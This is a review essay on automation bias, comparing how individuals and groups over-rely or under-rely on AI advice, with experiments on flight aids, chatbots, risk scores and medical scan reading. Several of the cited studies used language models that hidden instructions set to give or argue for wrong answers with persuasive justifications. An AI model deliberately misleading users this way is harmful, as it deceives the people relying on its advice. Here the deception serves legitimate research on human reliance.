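# Automation bias in individuals and in groups: does sharing a decision change how people rely on AI?

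## What trust, reliance and automation bias mean and how they are measured

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. A clerk who enters whatever the software suggests without opening the file shows it, and so does a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself. Most experiments on how people rely on artificial intelligence put one person in front of one system, but groups make many important decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, lists juries, parole boards, health care boards and hiring committees as examples.

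Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked individuals and panels of three to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Participants saw the defendant's age, record and current charge, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several American states have used. Each panel discussed the case and had to settle on one answer. When COMPAS wrongly predicts that a defendant will reoffend, it may mislead someone who would otherwise have correctly answered no. The question is whether sharing the decision makes people less likely to follow the wrong prediction.

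A panel of three should be more likely than one person to notice a problem if its members err independently, each looks as hard as someone working alone would, and anyone who notices speaks up. Testing these assumptions requires a precise definition of relying too much on a machine, but the everyday words for it tend to overlap in meaning.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, adopt a definition of trust that John Lee and Katrina See gave in 2004: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure it by asking. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is what people do: how often, or how far, the final decision follows the AI's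 recommendation. (Where the answer is a number, researchers can record how far an estimate moves toward the advice, which they call the weight on advice.)

Trust and reliance can occur separately. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Where both have been measured, the link is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire answers about relying on a system correlated at r = .425 with actually following its advice, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that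 trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

The gap between trust and reliance is harder to interpret in groups, because each member of a three-person panel has their own level of trust but the panel makes a single decision. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), 46 students solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI. Group members afterwards reported more trust in the AI, but showed less automation bias than students who worked alone.

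### Two ways to go wrong with a machine

The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and distinguishes two resulting errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction despite available information that contradicts it. Something close to this happened at the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People who used its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that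 the software was faulty.

A definition based on an individual does not fit the Post Office case well. The hundreds of prosecutions required many people, and having so many people involved did not prevent them.

Automation bias also describes how someone reaches a decision, which counting outcomes does not directly show. A juror who reads a whole case file and still agrees with a wrong prediction has made a mistake, but not by using the prediction as a substitute for reviewing the evidence. To detect the bias itself, researchers would have to observe whether people cross-check the output against the underlying data before accepting it, but most studies record only decisions. Omission errors are harder to count because there is no wrong recommendation to record, so researchers have to treat the lack of a warning as advice that nothing is wrong.

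### Ten decisions

The usual rates are easiest to understand through a small invented example. One person makes ten yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in seven of them. The person writes down an initial judgement for each decision before seeing the AI's advice.

| Case | Initial judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Final decision matches the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
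| 2 | right | right | right | yes |
| 3 | right | right | right | yes |
| 4 | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | yes |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | yes |
| 9 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | yes |

Chiang and colleagues use three rates, none of which needs the initial judgement:

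- Reliance = final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions = 7/10, or 70 per cent.
- Over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations = 2/3, or 67 per cent.
- Under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations = 2/7, or 29 per cent.

The over-reliance figure is based on only three cases, and real experiments often have no more. Chiang and colleagues gave each individual or panel six decisions that counted, drawn from a pool in which the algorithm was right on 56.7 per cent of the files. Each therefore saw between two and three wrong recommendations on average, so only averages over many participants are very informative.

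### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

The person in the table agreed with the AI seven times. In five of those cases (1 to 4, and 10), the initial judgement already matched the advice. The AI changed the answer only in case 5, for the better, and in case 8, for the worse. Even the over-reliance rate mixes the two situations, because it includes case 8, where the advice led the person from a correct answer to a wrong one, and case 10, where the person was wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical as well as a statistical difference between an adviser that talks a competent person out of the correct answer and one that merely shares the person's mistake.

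Their remedy is the initial judgement, an idea they borrow from older research on how people take advice from one another. Each decision then has a three-step record of initial judgement, AI advice and final decision. They set aside every case in which the first two agree, because nobody can say afterwards whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. In a yes-or-no task four patterns remain:

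- wrong, right, right: the person accepts a correction (case 5);
- wrong, right, wrong: the person clings to a mistake, which is undue self-reliance (cases 6 and 7);
- right, wrong, right: the person resists bad advice (case 9);
- right, wrong, wrong: the person gives up a correct answer for a wrong one (case 8).

Natali and colleagues call the last of these automation bias, and they call the sequence wrong, right, wrong "conservatism bias". The person accepted one of the AI's three corrections, a relative AI reliance of 1/3, and rejected one of its two misleading suggestions, a relative self-reliance of 1/2. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

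Researchers have not settled on this scheme. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the older rates, ten used Schemmer's, and two used a third scheme that sorts cases by whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Case 10 is over-reliance under the older rates, is not counted under Schemmer's, and is "detrimental reliance" under the third scheme. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour. There is more agreement on procedure, with 20 of the 22 experiments taking an initial judgement in at least part of their work.

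Schoeffer and colleagues note that people asked to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation may anchor on their first answer, and that many workplaces show the recommendation together with the case. Chiang and colleagues followed this workplace arrangement for the decisions that counted, showing the prediction from the start, so their rates measure agreement with the algorithm. If panels match the algorithm more often than individuals do, part of the difference could be that three people in discussion would have reached the same answer without it.

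It is not obvious whose initial judgement to use for a group. Natali and colleagues had some groups discuss each puzzle and give a joint answer before the AI's advice appeared. For the groups that saw the advice before they talked, the researchers averaged the members' private answers, weighted by confidence. Where they could apply both methods to the same groups, the averaged answers contained 38 errors and the discussed ones 32. A group that starts with more right answers has more that it could change to wrong ones, so the method used to get the initial judgement affects how much automation bias can appear in the final one.

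### Following a better adviser is sensible

High reliance does not prove bias. Suppose a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent. If nobody could spot a pattern in the machine's errors, the person should always accept its advice, even though this will occasionally mean giving up a correct answer. A single case of a correct first answer, wrong advice and a wrong final answer may therefore result from a good policy.

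Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They look only at cases where the initial judgement and the advice differ, and define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision goes with the AI in those cases:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI advice | AI advice ≠ initial judgement)

The benchmark is how much an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would rely on the AI. Relying more than that is over-reliance, and relying less is under-reliance. In the table, the person and the AI disagree in cases 5 to 9, and the person sides with the AI in two of the five, so γ is 40 per cent. The AI is right in three of the five. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad should follow it in all five, and would make seven correct decisions instead of six. Someone who can tell perfectly would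 follow it in exactly three, or 60 per cent. The person under-relies by either standard, even though the ordinary count shows over-reliance in two cases out of three.

Guo and colleagues find a contradiction in published experiments. People do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet they lose most of their points by accepting its errors. The researchers resolve this by splitting the loss into two parts, one due to following the AI too much or too little overall and the other due to following it in the wrong cases.

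Schoeffer and colleagues show how much accuracy can depend on which recommendations a person accepts, even when the reliance rate stays the same. Suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and a person accepts 70 per cent of its recommendations. If the person rejects exactly the wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If the person rejects only right ones, accuracy falls to 40 per cent. A person who accepts and rejects at random should expect 58 per cent accuracy (49 points from accepting right advice and 9 from rejecting wrong advice), which is worse than the 70 per cent they would get by accepting every recommendation.

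Now put a panel of three through the same ten cases.

| | Person alone | Panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Wrong advice followed | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Final decisions that match the AI | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The panel accepted one correction that the individual rejected and one error that the individual caught. It is no more accurate than the individual, but its under-reliance has halved and its over-reliance has reached 100 per cent. Whether this is worse depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and whether the people are there mainly to catch the AI's errors.

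For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is general. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

accuracy = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance)

When an AI is right about half the time, following its right and wrong advice more often barely changes accuracy, because the extra errors nearly cancel the extra correct decisions. The AI was right in 56.7 per cent of the cases in Chiang and colleagues' pool, so following both kinds of advice ten percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only about 1.3 points. Their panels did rely on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy was not significantly different. With a much more accurate AI, the same increase in reliance would have raised accuracy more.

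### Four settings

The three-step record fits some of the arrangements used in studies of AI and shared decisions better than others. It was designed for one person deciding with one AI system, which researchers call the dyadic setting. In that setting, the same person makes both the initial judgement and the final decision.

In a second arrangement, two people check the same output without conferring, as two readers of one X-ray might, and the study needs a rule for combining their answers. If one objection is enough to overrule the AI, over-reliance goes down and under-reliance goes up. Requiring both people to object has the opposite effect. The rule may therefore account for much of what such a study finds.

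A group that decides by discussion, like the panel of three, needs no such rule because its members have to persuade one another. A member with a well-founded doubt may persuade the others, or they may dismiss it. The AI only displays its recommendation and takes no part in the discussion.

In the fourth setting, the AI takes part in the discussion as a member of the group. Chiang et al. (2024) had an AI play devil's advocate in a group decision, arguing against the prevailing view. Reliance is harder to record here because the advice can arrive over several turns and respond to what people have just said, which makes it unclear where the initial judgement ends. So evidence that two separate readers catch each other's mistakes is weak evidence about a committee, and a committee that reads a risk score off a screen may behave quite differently once the AI can argue back.

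## How one person relies on one AI

Knowing how one person does a job with a machine helps in judging whether a group does it well. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka described an experiment that counted omission and commission errors by people working alone. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

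Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the students beforehand that the aid could make both kinds of error and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it left out, while students without it missed 0.18. The events were equally visible to everyone, so having the aid caused most of these omissions. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them and 23 per cent followed all six, although every student could say afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

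The aid still raised overall performance, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67. On the 88 events where it worked properly, correct responses rose from 71.85 to 83.03. By subtraction, on the twelve events where it failed, they fell from about 11.8 to about 5.6, so people using the aid caught fewer than half of its failures. The total is therefore a poor measure of how well a person catches them.

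Students followed the aid even though they thought it missed events. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of them, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who believed the aid was there to take over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors, and this link was stronger (r = .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors). Correlations among 39 students cannot establish a cause, but they suggest that people can doubt a machine and still rely on it to do the monitoring.

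### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Skitka's aid gave brief instructions about a display that students could check at a glance. A chatbot gives reasons with its answers, and checking them usually means working out the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

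Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification each time. Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 had no chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

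The 79.8 per cent of people who followed wrong advice overstates the harm, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Participants with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, so wrong advice lowered the score by about 14 percentage points. But only about half of the participants with a chatbot had looked at it. If an unopened chatbot makes no difference, the drop among those who opened it was about 27 points. That assumption is consistent with the second experiment, in which people who rarely opened the chatbot did about as well as people without one. So out of 100 people who asked and got a wrong answer, about 80 gave that answer, and about 27 of those would otherwise have been right.

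Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make some participants more careful by paying them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they received, against 20.0 per cent for the rest. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they had become more selective and not simply more suspicious. Wrong advice still lowered their scores, from 64.2 per cent of puzzles solved without the chatbot to 45.5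 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

### Money and feedback, one at a time

Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so their results don't show which was responsible for the effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied only the payment. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be sensible.

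In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people with AI available. With no money at stake, people without AI answered correctly in 27.5 per cent of cases and people with it in 9.2 per cent. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The researchers then offered 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". Under those rules it pays to answer only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI asked for its advice a little less often (4.93 times out of six, down from 5.44), and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Their confidence stayed at 73.5, so by their own estimate answering was a good bet. In a later experiment the payment rule appeared beside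 every question, and people declined more often, but only 8 per cent of the time with AI against 41 per cent without it. Money made people somewhat more careful and left most of the effect in place. (The sums were small, and a professional with a reputation to lose might respond more strongly.)

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

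In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95 per cent of those whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61 per cent of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Students therefore learned from the adviser's record, but not nearly enough, since the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Even when an adviser that had been right four times argued for a false answer, 96 per cent of students accepted it, though this group had only 24 students.

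Across the later experiments, people learned which advisers to rely on only when they got feedback. With feedback, they adopted the answer of a consistently right adviser 67 per cent of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the right adviser and 48 per cent for the wrong one. Many real decisions resemble the experiments without feedback. A parole board may wait years to learn whether it was right, and it never learns what a prisoner it kept in custody would have done if released.

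### Rejecting good advice

Older research found that people can also rely on algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion" in 2015, which Shaw and Nave summarise as people using an algorithm less after they see it make a mistake. This leads to worse decisions when the algorithm is still more accurate than the person. Other researchers found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks, and called this "algorithm appreciation".

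The results from Jones and colleagues suggest how both can be true. Their students relied heavily on the adviser from the start, and relied on it less only after feedback exposed its errors. People seem to become averse to an AI only after they see it make a mistake, and most of those who followed a chatbot's wrong answers in the puzzle and film experiments never learned that the answers were wrong.

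People can give good advice too little weight even when the adviser has made no visible mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in research on human advisers, people typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice (a weight on advice of roughly 0.33). The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence. Advice improved their performance, but by less than it could have, partly because they consistently gave their own judgement too much weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists underweighted the AI and treated its signal as independent of their own, although both had read the same image.

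Experience can make people more likely to reject an AI's advice without making them better at judging which advice to reject. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with labels from GPT-4 that were right 80 per cent of the time. When participants saw only the label, the tutors made the wrong decision on 66 per cent of the cases GPT-4 had mislabelled, compared with 75.5 per cent for the online recruits. But the tutors also rejected more of the correct labels, about 21 per cent compared with 13 per cent, calculated from the published averages. Across all conditions, 71.2 per cent of the tutors' judgements were correct, compared with 74.7 per cent of the online recruits'.

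The tutors were trained and more confident in overruling the AI, but without AI they were no better at the task than the people recruited online (69.6 and 71.4 per cent correct, not a significant difference). The study therefore provides little evidence about experts who do outperform the people around them. Both groups also got about half of the AI's problem cases wrong when they saw no label.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

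In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a medium-sized gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The combination's performance depended on which partner was stronger. Where the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One possible explanation is that a person who is better at the task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while a weaker person mostly makes the result worse. Chen and colleagues' participants fit the case where the AI was better, since accepting every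 label would have made them right 80 per cent of the time.

The same research group has since automated the analysis so that it can keep adding new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports 1,955 results, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. People with AI now score 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone, but this figure is based on only 171 results, from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Its uncertainty range (0.18 to 0.52) includes the 2024 value, so combinations have not necessarily got worse. Results vary widely between studies.

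The choice of comparison matters as much for groups as for individuals. A committee with AI might do better than one person with AI and still do worse than the AI alone.

### One person and several AIs

Agreement among advisers can sway a person even when all the advisers are machines. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in Japan to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their date again. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on 70 per cent of the cases. For each case, participants made a prediction, read each AI's advice and explanation in turn, and then made a final decision.

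Accuracy was slightly higher with three AIs than with one on two tasks. The average rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and the median rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. There was no significant difference on the recidivism task. Five AIs were no better than three.

In theory, the gain from extra advisers should be larger. If advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority view among three is right in 78 per cent of cases, and among five in 84 per cent. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were all decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some of their errors. People also did not simply follow the majority.

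Agreement among the AIs influenced people most. On the recidivism task with three AIs, participants who had started with a different answer switched to the majority answer 56 per cent of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 28 per cent when one disagreed. Unanimity was a reasonable cue, because the AIs were more often right when they agreed, but it also led people to abandon correct answers. On the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 60 per cent of the time when one AI disagreed with the others, and 21 per cent when all three agreed.

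When one of five AIs disagreed with the rest, switching fell from 67 to 38 per cent on the recidivism task and from 65 to 42 per cent on the dating task. A three-to-two split reduced switching further, but seeing the advice then no longer improved people's accuracy. People were more confident when the AIs agreed and less confident when they were closely divided. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

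Tsuchiya and Baba's participants and the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all wrote down an answer before they saw any advice. Answering first is a common proposal for reducing over-reliance because it makes people do some thinking that the advice might otherwise replace. It does not eliminate over-reliance, since the students often gave up their first answers. Neither study included people who saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first helped. It could also have a drawback if people anchor on their first answers.

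### Predictions for groups

The results for individuals suggest what to expect when several people share the decision. Each of these predictions could turn out false.

- Groups that learn the right answer after each decision should come to rely less on a bad AI. Without that feedback, talking among themselves should help only if some member can see the error without being told.
- Paying for accuracy should make groups reject more wrong advice, as it did with individuals who also got feedback. The effect may be weaker if members share one payment, which an experiment could test by paying some groups jointly and others person by person.
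- Deadlines should cut the number of errors that people catch and put right. When Shaw and Nave allowed 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected a wrong answer and replaced it with the right one in only 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 points fewer than without the limit. Since discussion takes time, groups may suffer more.
- Adding an experienced member should lead a group to reject more advice, good and bad. Accuracy should improve only if that member is better than the others without the AI, so researchers need to measure this first.
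- If members each write down an answer before the advice appears, the group should follow less of it, including advice that would have corrected a mistake. Testing this requires a comparison with groups that see the advice at once.
- One human objector should weaken the pull of a machine's answer, as one dissenting AI did. The objector may carry less weight than the machine, though. In the last of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people adopted a language model's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. The objector also has to notice the error first, and Skitka began to test whether a second person does so by giving her flight task to two-person crews.

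## Does a second person catch the machine's errors?

Skitka points out that most highly automated workplaces have more than one person available to watch the system. The usual argument for this is that if one person misses a machine's mistake, another may see it. That argument depends on four premises.

- The second person errs independently, so a failure that the first person overlooks is no more likely than any other to escape the second.
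- Each person checks as hard as someone working alone would.
- Each gives the machine's advice the weight it deserves.
- Anyone who notices a problem says so.

If the two people's errors are not independent, a second person may add little even if the other premises all hold. When both overlook the same things, they catch no more together than either would alone, however careful they are.

### How much two checks should catch

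Suppose that two people each miss 30 per cent of a machine's failures, and that one objection is enough to stop an error. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same failure 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that each person still misses 30 per cent of the machine's failures, but that in 20 per cent of failures both defer to the machine. The other 10 points come from the remaining 80 per cent of failures, where each person misses one in eight. If those misses are independent, both people miss one in 64 of these remaining failures, which adds 1.25 points and brings their joint miss rate to about 21 per cent. Adding the second person therefore cuts missed failures by less than a third, compared with more than two thirds if all their errors were independent.

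If m is the share of failures that each person misses, and c is the share on which everyone defers, then

share that both miss = c + (m − c)² / (1 − c)

| Failures on which everyone defers | One person misses | Two people both miss | Three people all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When everyone defers to the machine on the same 20 per cent of its failures, a third checker lowers the share that all of them miss by only one point, and adding more checkers cannot bring it below 20 per cent. Testing people one at a time cannot show which row applies, because one person misses 30 per cent in every row. Researchers have to give several people the same cases and see whether they miss the same ones.

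Two people who read the same wrong answer from a machine are both under pressure to accept it, so their errors can coincide. Working conditions can have the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Two colleagues who use the same software face the same extra effort, so they may let the same errors through. People who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer errors, so a pair with opposite views of AI might miss fewer of the same errors.

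Colleagues also share experience with the same machine. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes laboratory studies in which people did several flight tasks at once while automation handled one of them. They detected its failures poorly when its reliability stayed constant and much better when it varied. Two pilots who have spent years with the same dependable system may therefore both become less vigilant.

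### Committees of medical trainees

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's errors overlap with and without AI. They asked 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, all new to reading scans, to classify 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. Some trainees used an AI during a short training workshop, some while they read the 30 scans, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

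The trainees worked alone. The researchers then grouped the trainees' answers into committees of three, took the majority answer as each committee's decision, and compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if its members' errors had been independent.

| When the AI helped | One trainee correct | Committee of three correct | Committee if errors were independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
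| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| While reading scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees tended to make the same errors even without the AI. Those who never had it gained 2.7 points from voting, but would have gained 7.8 if their errors had been independent. When one of them misread a scan, on average 47 of the other 83 had misread it too. Some scans are harder than others, and novices tend to find the same ones hard.

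Getting the AI's help while reading the scans made the trainees' errors coincide less, although everyone saw the same advice. One likely reason is that the AI corrected many of the mistakes they had in common. Trainees who had its help only at this stage also went against it 67 per cent of the time on the five scans it got wrong. If all the trainees had copied the AI on every scan, each trainee and each committee would have been right 83.3 per cent of the time. That is more than nine points below the 92.6 per cent that independent committees of equally accurate people would have reached. How closely errors coincide therefore depends on how often people accept wrong advice as well as on whether they all see the same advice.

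AI help only during training had the opposite effect. These trainees had the largest shortfall of the four groups, although they read all 30 scans without the AI. They had all learned from the same ten cases with the same AI markings, and may have picked up the same blind spots.

These results count against the idea that shared advice always makes people err together. They are weaker evidence about whether a second person catches the machine's errors, because the shortfall is an average over all 30 scans and the AI was wrong on only five. If two trainees each independently followed a third of the AI's wrong classifications, both would follow 11 per cent of them. That share would be higher if they found the same scans hard. The committee members also did not speak to one another.

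By contrast, simulations in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021) suggested that groups of people using AI are far less effective than groups without it. The simulations were built on the paper's experiments, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. The paper proposes personalising the advice so that people do not all receive the same prompt, which worked for both individuals and crowds in the simulations.

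The two studies' results may differ because of what people knew beforehand. The trainees already made many of the same mistakes, so they had little independent knowledge to lose. People with more varied knowledge have more to lose when a single adviser draws them towards the same answers. Larger groups also have more to lose if their members start to make the same mistakes. When people judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time in a group of three and 95 per cent in a group of fifteen.

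### Pairs of students in the flight task

Real pairs can also talk, divide the work and distract each other. Skitka tested them with the simulated flight task that students had previously done alone. This time, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Everyone had the automated aid and the same warning as before that it could be wrong. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, so each crew of one or two could miss up to six events and follow up to six wrong instructions.

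Skitka randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the pilot and the other to be the co-pilot. The pilot tracked the moving target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the display while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Both learned every task, and Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

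The experiment also varied the crews' training and prompts. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" with each instruction from the aid.

Skitka had reasons to expect pairs to do better, besides having a second person watching. Psychologists had long found that people often perform better in company. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of others strengthens whatever response is already dominant, so a partner should make students watch the gauges more closely if they are already inclined to watch them. If they are inclined to wait for the aid to announce events, a partner could strengthen that habit instead. Skitka also knew that people often make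 less effort on a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing.

Crew size made no significant difference to either kind of error. Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Only training about the bias itself helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Crews with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), against 3.84 with normal training and 3.31 with orders to verify.

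Neither training nor the prompt reduced omission errors. The prompt was unlikely to, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. Someone who knows about commission errors can check when an instruction arrives, but avoiding omission errors means watching the gauges all the time, including when the aid gives no instruction.

### How much the null result shows

The abstract of *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on this experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes teams and people working alone as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. *Check the box!*, a later paper on AI in hiring, likewise describes crews and single decision-makers as equally subject to automation bias. The experiment does not establish that the two are equal, because a difference can exist without reaching statistical significance, and with 96 crews a modest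 one could easily have gone undetected.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the experiment could have detected. If the two members of each pair had checked independently, the overall average of 1.85 omissions implies about 2.6 for students working alone and 1.1 for pairs. With a standard deviation of 1.81 and 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. A gap of half an error would have reached significance only about one time in four. The result is therefore strong evidence against the full benefit of a second independent checker, but only weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

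The experiment does not show why the pairs gained so little, because Skitka counted errors but did not measure where the students looked or what they said to each other. When a pair missed an event, both students may have overlooked it, the co-pilot may have been busy multiplying, or the co-pilot may have seen it and kept quiet. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so anything the co-pilot noticed could prevent an error only if the pilot heard about it and acted.

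The co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they could give checking only part of their attention. Someone with no other task might have caught more errors. The setup is a fair model of a cockpit, where co-pilots have other duties too, but a poorer model of two doctors who each give a scan their full attention.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Students earning course credit have less practice than professional pilots and much less at stake. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a companion study with professional pilots in a NASA flight simulator. Wood reports that 19 of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although nothing else in the cockpit indicated a fire.

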